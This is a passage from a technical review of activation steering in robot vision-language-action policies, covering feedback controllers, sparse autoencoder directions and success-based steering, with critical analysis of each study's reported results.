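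The features differ more than their names suggest. Buurmeijer and colleagues limited how far the robot lifted an object while carrying it. Vertical displacement adds up all upward and downward movement over a rollout, so a hand that trembles by a centimeter can score as high as one that makes a single high lift. Speed has a different problem, because the right speed changes from one phase of a task to the next. A backbone edit that reliably raises the arm during transport could therefore have no consistent effect on either measure. Buurmeijer and colleagues found graded changes in upward movement in single predictions, whereas Khayatan and colleagues measured complete rollouts.

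The baseline also differed from the original method. Khayatan and colleagues fitted their probes to the speed or vertical movement of single actions and moved the reading to the 25th or 75th percentile of the recorded values. Buurmeijer and colleagues chose limits in centimeters, or trained on labels for whole rollouts, such as handle or rim. Khayatan and colleagues' version also ran throughout the task, not just while the robot was carrying something, and used a gate that depended on a linear classifier. When tested on SmolVLA's backbone, such classifiers were wrong at least 13% of the time, so the gate may have skipped some activations that needed the edit and changed others that didn't.

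The variance result also suggests that object choice may be easier to steer than speed because the policy was undecided between the objects. Without steering, π0.5 chose each of the two objects about equally often in both object tests. A small intervention could then determine which one it chose, whereas speed offers no such even choice. Shafran and Geva found that when a language model's text remained fluent, about 94.5% of the probability that an edit added went to words already among the most likely 2.5%, which is consistent with this explanation. Nobody has tested it on a robot, however, and an even split over 50 rollouts doesn't prove indecision. The policy could have been certain each time and made different choices because the scenes differed.

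Even if this explanation is right, it covers only some of the results. The unsteered robot took the coffee mug by its handle in 14% of rollouts, and the controller raised this to 74%, which multiplies the odds by about 17. Multiplying the odds of the banana by the same factor would take it from 52% to about 95%, close to the 50 out of 50 that Buurmeijer and colleagues observed. The perfect scores for objects may therefore reflect an easier starting point rather than a stronger edit. But the push on the mug was just as large, and there the policy clearly preferred the rim.

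The lift test fits the explanation even less well. Even the best of up to 100 chunks sampled from the unsteered policy rarely met the limits, so that policy produced hardly any suitable lifts. The controller produced them anyway, so it must have done more than shift the policy between options it already had. Flow matching allows this because the expert's output can move continuously to values that the unsteered policy would almost never sample.

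On balance, the lift result is good evidence that adding a vector to the backbone can control at least one continuous feature of π0.5's motion. It also makes it hard to defend a general claim that behavior in flow-matching models resists linear steering. Khayatan and colleagues' negative results better support the narrower claim that a direction fitted to predict a feature often fails to control it when applied at every moment of a task, and that the accuracy of the fit does not predict this failure.

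## Setting the strength during a task

One LIBERO task is to put a yellow and white mug in a microwave and close the door. In *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Babu, Kotevska and colleagues steered OpenVLA to carry the mug higher. In the rollouts they show, the unsteered arm stayed low and placed the mug badly, while steering at a constant high strength lifted the mug into the roof of the microwave. Constant steering pushes upward equally hard throughout the task, so the extra height that helps while the arm crosses the table becomes harmful when the mug has to pass under the roof.

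The methods described so far deal with this only partly. Buurmeijer and colleagues applied their lift limits only while the robot was carrying something. DiMaS, from Khayatan and colleagues, skips activations that its gate classifies as already right, but moves the rest by the same fixed share. CTRL-STEER, from Babu and colleagues, measures the robot's motion at every step and uses the result to set the strength.

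### Height, speed and a single step

Babu and colleagues distinguish quantities that exist at one moment, such as hand height, from quantities defined over time, such as speed and smoothness. They argue that because OpenVLA computes each action from the current image alone, a single run of the network can't compute speed, and a direction correlated with speed doesn't necessarily control it.

This argument goes too far for speed. OpenVLA outputs movements, and at five commands a second, a command to move 4 cm amounts to a commanded speed of 20 cm/s. The argument works better for smoothness, which depends on how the current command differs from the last one. It also applies to the arm's actual speed, since the arm may lag behind its commands.

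### A controller for the strength

Babu and colleagues chose the neurons for CTRL-STEER with a variant of the value-vector method. They searched for the vectors closest to "up", "down", "left", "right", "forward" and "backward", removed those with mixed meanings by hand, and kept ten.

The *steering error* e is the target value minus the measured one. The target for height is twice the hand's starting height, and the target for speed is 30 cm/s. The unsteered robot never reached either target, so the error is usually positive and the controller usually applies steering.

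A *PID controller*, a standard tool in engineering, turns the error into a strength by adding a proportional, an integral and a derivative term:

α = 4.0 · e + 0.5 · (sum of the errors so far) + 1.0 · (e − previous e)

CTRL-STEER keeps α between 0 and 20. If the hand starts at 0.60 m, the target is 1.20 m. As the hand rises to 0.70 m and then 0.80 m, the error falls from 0.60 m to 0.50 m and then 0.40 m.

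- The proportional term responds to the current error: 4.0 × 0.40 = 1.60.
- The integral term responds to errors that persist: 0.5 × (0.60 + 0.50 + 0.40) = 0.75.
- The derivative term responds to the trend: 1.0 × (0.40 − 0.50) = −0.10. It is negative because the error is shrinking, which helps prevent overshooting.

The new strength is 2.25.

The integral term is needed because a proportional controller settles short of its target. Suppose the policy alone would hold the arm at 0.80 m, and each unit of strength raises it by 5 cm. With only the proportional term, the arm stops at about 0.87 m, still 0.33 m below the target. That error produces a strength of 1.33, which is just enough to hold the arm 7 cm above its usual height. The integral term keeps growing until the error is gone. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, 2025) had already used the same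 three terms in language models, with successive layers in place of successive moments. It treats common constant edits as proportional control and proves that they can't remove this leftover error.

None of this solves the microwave problem, though. As the arm lowers the mug towards the door, the height error grows, so the PID controller pushes upwards harder just when the arm needs to move down. The controller receives no information about whether the task is going well.

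Babu and colleagues therefore also trained a controller by reinforcement learning, with a separate controller for each task. At each step it receives 31 numbers: the activations of the ten neurons, how much each has changed, the ten previous strengths, and how far the rollout has progressed. It outputs a strength for each neuron. Its reward is the measured height or speed, plus a bonus for completing the task. It starts from the PID controller's strengths. In the speed test, controllers trained without that start averaged 71% task success, about the same as the unsteered robot.

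### Whether the arm moved higher or faster

Babu and colleagues ran 20 rollouts of each of the 40 LIBERO tasks with each method. The table gives averages over the four suites.

| Steering | Mean height (m) | Task success, height test | Mean speed (cm/s) | Task success, speed test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.792 | 71.37% | 14.2 | 71.37% |
| Constant, strength 5 | 0.791 | 70.8% | 14.4 | 71.6% |
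| Constant, strength 10 | 0.790 | 71.3% | 14.1 | 57.9% |
| Constant, strength 20 | 0.756 | 27.37% | 12.3 | 1.8% |
| PID | 0.791 | 71% | 14.3 | 72.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.787 | 73.88% | 14.2 | 76.12% |

Feedback barely changed the height and speed it was meant to control. It did not shift the mean height by more than 3 cm or the mean speed by more than 0.6 cm/s in any suite, and the largest shift in height was downwards. Success rates were clearly higher with feedback largely because the steering had so little effect on the robot.

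Strength 20 changed the motion, often in the wrong direction. It lowered the arm's mean height in all four suites and its mean speed in two. Babu and colleagues observed that the robot often failed to grasp the first object, which kept the arm low. The arm's fastest movements became faster, so it seems to have moved in bursts between long pauses.

One possible reason for the weak effect is that the PID controller's strength stayed too low. Babu and colleagues give the controller a horizon of 20 steps. If the integral term sums only the last 20 errors, the strength levels off at 1.6 + 4.0 = 5.6 when the arm in the example stays at 0.80 m, and a constant strength of 5 had almost no effect. If the term summed every error instead, it would grow by 0.2 per step, and the strength would reach 20 after about 90 steps of a rollout that can last 900. That would probably have ruined the tasks, as a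 constant 20 did. The controller also sets all ten neurons to the same value, so if both "up" and "down" neurons are among them, their effects may partly cancel.

The gains in task success from reinforcement learning are uncertain too. With 800 rollouts per method, the margin of error for a difference between methods is about 4 points, so the 2.5-point gain in the height test could be chance. The 76.12% success rate for speed includes 66.5% for the long tasks, but the listed results for those ten tasks average 58%, the same as without steering. Replacing 66.5% with 58% would lower the overall rate to 74%.

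Feedback also does not clearly outperform constant steering when both are fitted to each task. In the height test, the best constant strength for each task gives an average success rate of 75.6%, against 73.88% for reinforcement learning. Picking the best of three strengths from 20 rollouts each inflates the 75.6% figure, but training a controller for each task is also a form of tuning. In the microwave task, the unsteered robot, the best constant strength and both controllers all succeeded in half of their rollouts.

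### Clearer gains on other tests

Babu and colleagues also tried the method on X-VLA, another vision-language-action model, in the LIBERO suite that varies the goal. They measured the "area above threshold", which adds up how far the hand is above a fixed height at each step. It rose from 162 without steering to 183 with PID and 400 with reinforcement learning, while task success stayed at about 60%.

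The area depends on how long the arm stays above the threshold as well as how high it rises, so a large area doesn't necessarily mean strong steering. An arm 10 cm above the threshold for 200 steps produces twice the area of one that stays there for 100. With reinforcement learning, X-VLA's mean height fell slightly, from 1.041 to 1.037 m, and so did the height it exceeded 5% of the time. Longer rollouts are therefore a likelier explanation for the larger area than a higher arm. A constant strength of 20 produced the largest area, 627, but only 25% task success.

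The speed results for OpenVLA on simulated pick-and-place tasks from BridgeData V2 are more convincing, since a longer rollout doesn't by itself raise the mean speed.

| Steering | Mean speed (cm/s) | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9 | 40% |
| Constant, strength 20 | 25.2 | 14.9% |
| PID | 18.9 | 45.8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 21.4 | 48.9% |

Reinforcement learning moved the speed about a third of the way to the 30 cm/s target with no apparent loss of task success. This is the best evidence that CTRL-STEER can control a feature, although it comes from one set of tasks and the averages are reported without margins of error.

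Training the controller directly on the tracking error can produce larger effects. *Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing* (Das, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) steers a small network that flies eight simulated quadrotors to their goals around obstacles. A sparse autoencoder encodes one of the network's activations, a vector of 30 numbers. A second network, trained by reinforcement learning, then scales and shifts a few entries of the encoding at every step. This second network receives each quadrotor's target velocity, whereas CTRL-STEER's learned controller receives only the neuron activations and the time.

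Over 1,000 simulated environments, the average velocity error fell from 0.322 to 0.085 m/s, and the share of quadrotors that reached their goals safely stayed at about 89%. A fixed edit reduced the error only to 0.305 m/s. When the quadrotors had to fly in a square formation, a fixed edit made the formation worse, and no quadrotor reached its goal safely.

When the second network could only add, the velocity error fell to 0.129 m/s, but 19% of episodes had a collision, compared with about 1% when it could also multiply. A network that instead corrected the motor commands, with the same reward and amount of training, tracked the velocity poorly and almost never reached the goals, so extra training alone doesn't explain the benefit. However, Das and colleagues' method needs a simulator and a reward for each new behaviour, and they haven't tried it on a vision-language-action model.

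### When to push and how hard

Feedback can change an edit's strength or determine whether the edit is applied at all. *SteerAct* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested these choices separately on π0.5, using a method that steers towards task success. The method intervenes only when the rollout so far provides enough evidence and resembles earlier failures.

On nine tasks, choosing the strength at each decision gave 77.7% task success, compared with 75.8% for a fixed strength applied at the same times. With 1,800 rollouts per setting, this difference could be chance. Timing had a much larger effect. On eight tasks from another benchmark, the full method raised success from 23.63% to 36.13%, but steering with no restriction on timing lowered it to 22.38%. Waiting for a fixed 10 or 20 decisions before steering raised success only to about 25%.

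In *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (2026), a human operator steers navigation robots only after seeing them commit to a wrong choice or get stuck in a loop.

A detector can also track the stages of a task. *TempoBridge* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2026) trained a small network on 40 demonstrations to recognise when a task moves from its first stage to its second, such as from picking up an object to putting it down. It uses this network to change the robot's speed partway through the task, by multiplying π0.5's movement commands by 1.3 or 0.7. *TempoBridge* doesn't edit activations, but the same detector could in principle switch off an upward push before the mug reaches the microwave.

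### Feedback from layer to layer

The *World-Action Linear Quadratic Regulator* (WA-LQR) measures its error inside the network instead of on the robot, and doesn't aim for a particular height or speed. In *Steering Robustness into World Action Models via Mechanistic Interpretability and Optimal Control*, Hong, Skifstad and colleagues (2026) designed it for world-action models, which predict future images as well as actions. They wanted robots to keep succeeding when the camera had moved, the gripper started in an unusual position, or noise covered the images.

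The method relies on *local linearity*, meaning that a network layer can behave almost like a linear function when the changes to its input are small. For example, the function x² has a slope of 6 at x = 3, so the slope predicts that raising x by 0.1 will raise the result by 0.6, close to the true increase of 0.61. Hong and colleagues made small random changes to the activations of Cosmos-Policy, one of their models, and compared each layer's output with the linear prediction. The outputs closely matched the predictions in direction and size throughout the run. The slopes were also similar for 25 inputs from five tasks, so the method can compute them once and reuse them.

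WA-LQR then works as follows:

1. Collect pairs of activations with and without the disturbance, such as a clean and a noisy version of the same image, and subtract one from the other. For the gripper, the pairs are successful and failed rollouts.
2. Find 64 directions that capture most of these differences. This is the "reduced order", and it makes the calculation affordable, because full activations are far too large.
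3. Set a target for how strongly the activation should point along the average difference.
4. At each layer, measure the distance from the target and add a correction in proportion to it.

A *linear quadratic regulator* supplies the size of the correction. It minimises the squared error plus a penalty r times the squared push, added up over all the layers. With one layer and an error of 1, a push of u leaves an error of 1 − u, and the cost (1 − u)² + r·u² is lowest at

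u = 1 / (1 + r)

With r = 1 the push removes half of the error, and with r = 9 it removes a tenth. With several layers, the regulator's push also depends on how later layers will change the error. If the next layer doubles every error, an error of 1 can be removed with a push of 1 before that layer but needs a push of 2 after it, which carries four times the penalty.

Hong and colleagues raise r with each action chunk, so the steering is strongest at the start of a rollout and then fades. The schedule doesn't depend on what the robot is doing, so WA-LQR adapts to the activations but not to the phase of the task.

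### Predicting which models will steer

Before steering anything, Hong and colleagues tried to predict where steering would work. They reduced each activation to three numbers, because a few examples with thousands of numbers each can almost always be separated. They fitted a flat boundary between the two groups and computed its *hinge loss*, which is the average of a score given to each example. An example scores 0 if it lies well on the correct side, between 0 and 1 if it is on the correct side but close to the boundary, and more than 1 if it is on the wrong side. Perfect separation gives a loss of 0, and a boundary no better than guessing gives about 1.

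The losses were low for Cosmos-Policy and DiT4DiT and high for LingBot-VA, so Hong and colleagues expected the first two models to respond well to steering and the third to respond poorly. They tested this on the long LIBERO tasks, with a constant edit as a comparison.

| Model and disturbance | No steering | Constant edit | WA-LQR | Rollouts per method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Policy, camera moved | 46.0% | 49.3% | 59.3% | 150 |
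| Cosmos-Policy, gripper moved | 61.3% | 63.3% | 72.7% | 150 |
| Cosmos-Policy, image noise | 26.7% | 67.3% | 58.7% | 150 |
| DiT4DiT, gripper moved | 65.7% | 65.8% | 71.7% | 120 |
| DiT4DiT, image noise | 15.6% | 43.3% | 48.9% | 90 |
| LingBot-VA, camera moved | 48.0% | 41.0% | 51.0% | 100 |
| LingBot-VA, gripper moved | 72.0% | 72.0% | 75.0% | 100 |
| LingBot-VA, image noise | 59.0% | 38.0% | 56.0% | 100 |

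The prediction largely held. WA-LQR improved Cosmos-Policy under all three disturbances and hardly changed LingBot-VA. DiT4DiT gained a lot under image noise, but its 6-point gain with a moved gripper was within the margin of error.

In the camera tests, the two models started at about the same level and only Cosmos-Policy improved clearly, so a higher starting point doesn't explain LingBot-VA's result there. It could explain the noise result, because LingBot-VA already succeeded in 59% of rollouts with noisy images, and a model that noise barely affects might also have activations that are hard to tell apart. Hong and colleagues also tested LingBot-VA on groups of tasks that they had chosen for Cosmos-Policy, which could have put it at a disadvantage. But steering LingBot-VA on the same task that supplied the directions didn't work much better. Success rose from 65% to 70% for the camera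 and from 65% to 75% for the gripper, and fell from 85% to 70% for noise, all with only 20 rollouts.

The evidence that feedback beats a constant edit is less clear. On Cosmos-Policy, WA-LQR scored 9 to 10 points higher than the constant edit for the camera and gripper, slightly less than the margin of error, and the constant edit did better with image noise. Feedback's clearest advantage is on LingBot-VA with noisy images, where the constant edit cut task success by 21 points and WA-LQR cut it by 3.

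The constant edit's good result with noise also depended on a narrow choice of strength. Cosmos-Policy succeeded in 67% of rollouts at a strength of 0.1, 51% at 0.05, 33% at 0.15 and none at 0.2. The best range differed between tasks. Raising the strength from 0.1 to 0.15 left one task's success rate at 80% but cut another's from 77% to 13%. Hong and colleagues compared these strengths on the same five tasks as in the main results, which favours the constant edit in those results. They also tuned WA-LQR's settings, then applied them to other tasks in the same scene.

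For each disturbance, Hong and colleagues computed everything on one task and then also steered four others. Averaged over the four new tasks, WA-LQR raised Cosmos-Policy's success rate from 49% to 59% with a moved camera, from 65% to 76% with a moved gripper, and from 24% to 55% with noise. The results varied between tasks. With the camera moved, one new task went from 57% to 83% and another only from 10% to 13%. Hong and colleagues chose the new tasks because their activations resembled those of the first task, so they weren't a random sample. They acknowledge having no interpretable way to tell in advance which tasks will share a direction, so each new setting needs its own analysis.

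## Directions found without labels: sparse autoencoders

The steering methods described so far all start from something a person chose in advance, such as the word "slow", a lift height in centimetres or a kind of camera disturbance. A *sparse autoencoder* instead learns a large set of directions from recorded activations without labels, and researchers then try to work out what each direction does. This can reveal controls that nobody would have thought to label. Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, found a direction in π0.5 that becomes active when the robot grasps a lid, whether the lid belongs to a metal pot or a paper cup.

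### Splitting an activation into parts

An autoencoder has two halves. The encoder turns an activation h into a list of coefficients z, one for each direction d in a learned dictionary. The decoder multiplies each direction by its coefficient and adds them up, along with a constant vector b, to give an approximate copy of the activation:

ĥ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + … + b

In the classic version, training minimises

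‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + |z₃| + …)

The first term penalises an inaccurate copy. The second pushes most coefficients to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two.

Suppose the activation is (3, 4), b is zero, and the dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder can reconstruct the activation exactly as 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, or as 5 times the third. The coefficients add up to 7 with two directions and 5 with one, so the penalty is lower for the single direction. If the network adds (0.6, 0.8) whenever the gripper closes, the autoencoder can find that direction without labels for when the gripper closes.

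Most of the robot studies replace the penalty with a hard limit on the number of coefficients, keeping only the largest. Swann and colleagues keep 100 of 2,048 in π0.5's backbone, and Jin and colleagues keep 64 on average. Papers on autoencoders call the learned directions "features", a different sense of the word from a feature of the robot's motion.

There are two ways to steer with a learned direction. One is to add αd to the activation, as with any steering vector. The other is to multiply the direction's current coefficient by α:

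h ← h + (α − 1) · z · d

Setting α to 0 removes the direction, and setting it to 1.5 makes the direction 50% stronger. If the true activation is (3.1, 4), removing 5 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves (0.1, 0), so the part that the autoencoder failed to copy remains. Multiplying can't switch on an inactive direction, because its coefficient is zero.

The first attempt to steer a robot policy this way was a 2025 workshop paper by Khan, Boskov and colleagues, *Controlling Vision–Language–Action Policies through Sparse Latent Directions*. They inserted an autoencoder trained on a text-only Llama model into Magma, a robot policy built on the same language model. They compared activations from similar scenes in which the gripper should open or close, and steered along the average difference in the autoencoder's coefficients. In a simulated task of putting a carrot on a plate, steering kept the gripper open for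 longer, but it also made other directions more active. The paper covers only this one behaviour.

Khan and colleagues also replaced the original activation with the autoencoder's edited copy, which can change the model's behavior even without the edit because the copy is imperfect. When Jin and colleagues replaced OpenVLA's activations with unedited copies, task success fell from 68% to 34.8% at the last layer and to almost zero at three earlier layers, although every copy captured at least 91% of the variance. π0.5 kept at least 95% success. It doesn't sort actions into bins, so a small error can't switch its output from one bin to another. Khan and colleagues don't report a run with an unedited copy, so copying errors could have caused some of the change in the gripper.

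### General and memorised directions

Swann and colleagues trained autoencoders on π0.5 and OpenVLA, averaging the activations of all tokens at each time step. They inspected 120 randomly chosen directions and could match 95 of them to a recognisable event or visual state, though sometimes that state was a single scene from the training data. They call a direction *general* if it responds to the same kind of event across many tasks and scenes, and *memorised* if it is active mainly in one recording or a few similar ones.

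To sort thousands of directions, they labelled 15 of each kind by hand and fitted a classifier to four measurements: how many times a direction switches on per recording, the share of recordings in which it is active, its average strength, and how long it stays on relative to the length of the recording. For LIBERO, the probability that a direction is general is 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), where

s = −4.20 + 1.89 · onsets + 1.80 · coverage + 0.52 · strength − 0.36 · run length

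The classifier labelled nearly everything as memorised.

| Model and data | Directions at one backbone layer | General | Memorised | Memorised, all tested layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, LIBERO | 2,044 | 32 | 98.4% | 97.4% |
| π0.5, DROID | 2,046 | 104 | 94.9% | 89.2% |
| OpenVLA, one LIBERO suite | 1,775 | 8 | 99.5% | 99.5% |

These shares probably overstate memorisation. One direction in π0.5 is active at the start of 73% of LIBERO recordings, when the arm is in its home position, whatever the scene or task. Because it switches on only once per recording, it gets s ≈ −1.02 and a 27% probability of being general. Any direction that switches on only once per recording gets a probability below 50%, even if it is active in every recording, unless it is unusually strong. The lid direction is also classified as memorised, because few DROID recordings involve lids. Swann and colleagues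 acknowledge both errors.

They conclude that larger and more varied training data produces more general directions. This is plausible, but they fitted a separate classifier for DROID, and the two classifiers can disagree about identical measurements. The DROID classifier would give the home-position direction a 64% probability of being general. Some of the difference between the datasets may therefore come from the classifiers.

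To test steering, Swann and colleagues chose two general directions and added each to π0.5's activations in three LIBERO tasks. The first is normally active when the hand is above an object, just before a grasp. Adding it made the robot move to the object and hover over it without picking it up. The second is active while the robot carries an object to its destination. Adding it made the robot skip the grasp and go straight to the destination, and in one task the robot pushed the basket out of the way. Some memorised directions pushed the arm a particular way, and others seemed to make the robot replay a memorised motion.

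The effects of the two general directions matched their labels in several tasks, which is good evidence that the directions influence behaviour. They are less useful as controls, since both stopped the robot from doing its task. The results are also descriptions of example rollouts, without success rates, and are probably among the best cases. Swann and colleagues found that many directions with a clear activation pattern had weak or unpredictable effects when used for steering. They add on their project page that a learned direction is not guaranteed to represent a single concept.

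### When the scene already determines the task

A policy can also encode information that it hardly needs, and the clearest example is the instruction. The first version of *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) concluded that vision completely dominates language, based on more than 25,000 rollouts of π0.5, OpenVLA-OFT and ACT, a small policy without language. Probes could tell different kinds of instruction apart with 99.3% accuracy, but giving the robot an empty instruction instead of the correct one did not significantly change its success rate.

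The current version covers five vision-language-action models and over 420,000 rollouts, and its results are less extreme.

| Model | LIBERO suite | Correct instruction | Empty instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Objects | 91.0% | 31.6% |
| π0.5 | Layouts | 91.0% | 55.0% |
| π0.5 | Goals | 92.6% | 5.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Objects | 100% | 96.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Layouts | 92.0% | 58.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Goals | 98.0% | 12.0% |

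The ten tasks in the goal suite share one scene, so the image can't show which task the robot should do, and both models need the instruction. In the object suite, OpenVLA-OFT succeeds almost every time without an instruction, but SmolVLA's success rate fell from 89.2% to zero, so a clear scene isn't enough for every model. A model can also respond to an instruction without understanding it. When told not to do a task, π0.5 did it anyway in 29 of 30 rollouts.

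### Copying activations from another task

Grant and colleagues also tested whether activations recorded during one task would make the robot repeat that task in another scene. They recorded π0.5's activations as it successfully completed one task, then ran it on a different task. At every step, they overwrote the activations of all the action tokens in the last two layers of the action expert with the recorded ones. In 99.6% of 1,968 rollouts, the robot's actions were closer to those for the recorded task than to those for the new task, and it completed the new task only 2.6% of the time. When they used random vectors of the same size instead, the actions were not closer to those for the recorded task.

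Grant and colleagues repeated the test on a UR10e, an industrial arm, with π0.5 fine-tuned for it. The arm followed the recorded task in all 26 rollouts in one direction and in 18 of 26 in the other. When they moved the recorded task's object 10–15 cm, the arm still went to the object's old position in all 50 rollouts, sometimes closing on empty air. They conclude that the policy stores motor programs tied to fixed positions in the workspace.

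Their edit would probably have produced these results in any case, because overwriting every action token this close to the output is nearly the same as playing back the recorded commands. On the real arm, they also reused the recording's starting noise. In SmolVLA, where the edit replaced only part of what each layer passes on, 52.1% of rollouts followed the recorded task. Without the edit, the policy on the UR10e went to the moved object, so it wasn't relying on fixed positions alone.

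Tests that don't edit activations provide better evidence for the same worry. Grant and colleagues cite LIBERO-PRO results in which moving the objects cut π0.5's success rate from 92–98% to 8–38%.

### What this means for directions based on words

Strengthening a word in a policy's activations should have little effect if the scene alone determines what the policy does. This doesn't explain why Jin and colleagues failed to steer their robot by colour, because the scene left the choice of chips open and language should have mattered a great deal.

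Another experiment by Grant and colleagues suggests that the problem may be how researchers compute and apply the direction. They replaced each instruction in the goal suite with meaningless filler of the same length. To find a direction for a task, they took the average difference between π0.5's activations with the real instruction and with the filler. They added this direction to the instruction tokens only, at an early layer of the backbone.

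| Edit to π0.5 with the filler instruction | Chosen task completed |
|---|---|
| None | 12 of 150 |
| Direction for the chosen task | 113 of 150 |
| Random direction of the same size | 6 of 150 |
| Direction for another task | 2 of 150 |

With the real instruction, the robot completed 139 of 150, so a single direction can convey most of what π0.5 needs from an instruction. The direction worked at layers 2 and 5, but a pilot test at layers 9 and 13 failed. A value vector that promotes the word "red" may be a poor match for the activations a real instruction produces.

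An autoencoder preserved much of this signal. At layer 5, a direction built from its 32 most relevant entries led to 64 successes, compared with 74 for the full direction. But researchers had to use real instructions to choose those entries, so the search no longer worked without labels. The test shows only that a direction can supply a missing goal in a scene where the policy already knows the task. Grant and colleagues didn't test whether it can override a competing instruction.

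### Directions tied to physical events

Swann and colleagues watched video to work out what their directions meant. Jin and colleagues automated much of this by starting from the robot's movements:

1. They find the key moments of each rollout, which are the fewest points that reproduce the hand's path when joined by straight lines. There are usually four to seven.
2. They group similar moments from different rollouts of the same task, using the camera images, the robot's state and the time. A group might contain all the moments when the gripper closes on a bowl.
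3. They score each direction by how sharply its coefficient rises, falls or spikes at those moments.

A coefficient that stays at 5 throughout scores zero, while one that jumps from 0 to 2 as the gripper closes scores well.

In OpenVLA's last layer, removing one of the five directions with the highest event scores cut task success by an average of 19.2 percentage points. Removing one of the five that were most active overall cut it by 4.5 points, and removing a random one had no clear effect. In π0.5's action expert, where removing almost any highly active direction ruins the task, the event scores added little.

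The directions weren't specific to the tasks their events came from. When Jin and colleagues removed a direction linked to an event in one long LIBERO task, OpenVLA's success fell by 17.8 points on that task and by 17.3 points on a different one. The directions may contribute to movements that many tasks share, such as reaching and grasping.

They also tried to change a motion without spoiling the task by scaling directions in π0.5's action expert. In each of two bowl-placing tasks, they tested three high-scoring and three random directions. Scaling one direction in each task to 1.5 times its strength raised the bowl 6.1 cm higher in one task and 7.2 cm higher in the other, and all 50 rollouts succeeded. This is the best evidence so far that a direction found by an autoencoder can adjust a motion safely.

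However, one of the two directions came from the random group, so the event scores hadn't identified it. The two were also the best of twelve, so their gains overstate what a typical direction would produce. In follow-up tests with two other high-scoring directions and new starting positions, one raised a bowl by 0.9 cm, and the other lifted a milk carton no higher than a random direction did.

On the Mobile ALOHA robot, Jin and colleagues weakened selected directions in the last layer of the action expert, and the hand ended up farther from the chips named in the instruction. They couldn't reliably control which colour the robot approached.

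### Active during a behaviour, or a cause of it

A direction that is active during every grasp may help close the gripper, or it may only encode the sight of an object between the fingers. Removing the direction doesn't settle which, because the grasp could fail if the removal disrupts something the robot needs for every movement, even if the direction doesn't control the gripper.

Almost any large enough edit can also do damage. On 20 LIBERO tasks, Jin and colleagues partly suppressed one selected autoencoder direction per task in π0.5's action expert, which lowered success from 99% to 77%. Edits of the same size along random directions lowered it to 89%. Edits along directions from principal component analysis, a much simpler method that finds where activations vary most, lowered it to 79.5%, almost as much as the autoencoder's directions did.

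Amplification is a stricter test, because it has to produce more of a particular motion. The direction that had raised a bowl by 0.9 cm could adjust a lift that the policy was already making but not start one. It failed the test when Jin and colleagues replaced the instruction with an unrelated one. Amplifying it then reduced the average lift by 4.1 cm, although the robot still put the bowl on the stove in 9 of 30 rollouts without steering.

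The directions also depend on the autoencoder, and one that works may have no counterpart in another autoencoder. When Jin and colleagues trained several autoencoders on the same activations with different random starts, at most two of the five highest-scoring directions matched between any pair. Swann and colleagues found more agreement, but with a looser test that compared when the most active directions switched on.

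Memorised directions may also fail to steer the robot in new scenes. If a direction is active only in recordings of one kitchen, its coefficient will usually be zero in another kitchen, so multiplying the coefficient will do nothing. Adding the direction does change the activations, but the later layers have learned to respond to it only alongside the original scene, so there is no reason to expect the change to produce a useful motion.

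Even the whole dictionary may not fit a new setting. Grant and colleagues trained an autoencoder on the first layer of X-VLA while it performed LIBERO tasks, and it captured 99% of the variance in those activations. It captured only 34% at the same layer when X-VLA ran a different simulated robot. By the middle of the network, the LIBERO autoencoders reconstructed the new robot's activations no better than using the average activation every time.

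## Steering towards success instead of a chosen behaviour

Autoencoders find directions without labels, but someone still has to work out what each direction does. Researchers can skip that step by labelling whole rollouts as successes or failures and pushing the policy's activations towards those it had when it succeeded. They try to raise the task success rate directly instead of choosing a height, a speed or an object. In other steering studies, researchers track the success rate to check whether steering has harmed performance.

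This approach requires a policy that already succeeds at the task some of the time. In one altered LIBERO scene, π0.5 gets a milk carton into a basket in 19% of rollouts. The network can evidently compute the right movements, and a small change to its activations might make it do so more often. If it never succeeded, there would be no activations from successful rollouts to steer towards. Hong and colleagues used the contrast between successful and failed rollouts for one of their disturbances, the moved gripper. Two other methods, RoboIRS and COAST, rely on it entirely.

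### A failure classifier for each layer and token

Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RoboIRS*, steered π0.5 on tasks from LIBERO-PRO. The model had trained on the original LIBERO scenes but not on the altered ones. Their method, published in October 2026, has five steps:

1. They collect up to ten successful and ten failed rollouts of a task and record the activations in the action expert. The expert has 18 layers and represents a chunk of ten actions as ten tokens.
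2. They label every moment of every rollout. All moments of a successful rollout count as success. A failed rollout counts as failure only from the moment the hand leaves the region it passed through in the successful ones.
3. They train a linear classifier for each layer and each action token to predict the failure label. That makes 180 classifiers per task, which take under three minutes to train.
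4. In each layer, they pick the token whose classifier does best on held-out rollouts.
5. While the robot runs, they shift those 18 activations along the classifiers' weights, at the last of the ten denoising steps.

The edit to each activation h is

h ← h + s · α · ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

where v holds the classifier's weights and s is +1 or −1. The factor ‖h‖ scales the push to the size of the activation, so α = 0.1 always means a shift of 10% of the activation's length. If h is (3, 4), its length is 5. With v = (0, 2), α = 0.1 and s = +1, the edit adds 0.5 to the second number and gives (3, 4.5).

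π0.5 adds only a tenth of the expert's output to the action chunk at each denoising step, so an edit at the last step alone can't change the motion very much. This restraint seems to help, because editing at all ten steps gave a smaller improvement.

On 15 tasks, steering raised the average success rate from 44.4% to 66.2%. With 150 rollouts per task and condition, the margin of error on that difference is about 3 points. Twelve tasks improved, one stayed the same and two got slightly worse. The largest gain was on putting a bowl on a plate, where the success rate rose from 33% to 97%.

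Lei and colleagues also tried two tasks on a real arm, with backgrounds that differed from those in the demonstrations. The arm removed a memory module from a motherboard in 22 of 50 trials, up from 12, and pulled out a USB connector in 16 of 50, up from 6. The average success rate rose from 18% to 38%, with a margin of error of about 12 points.

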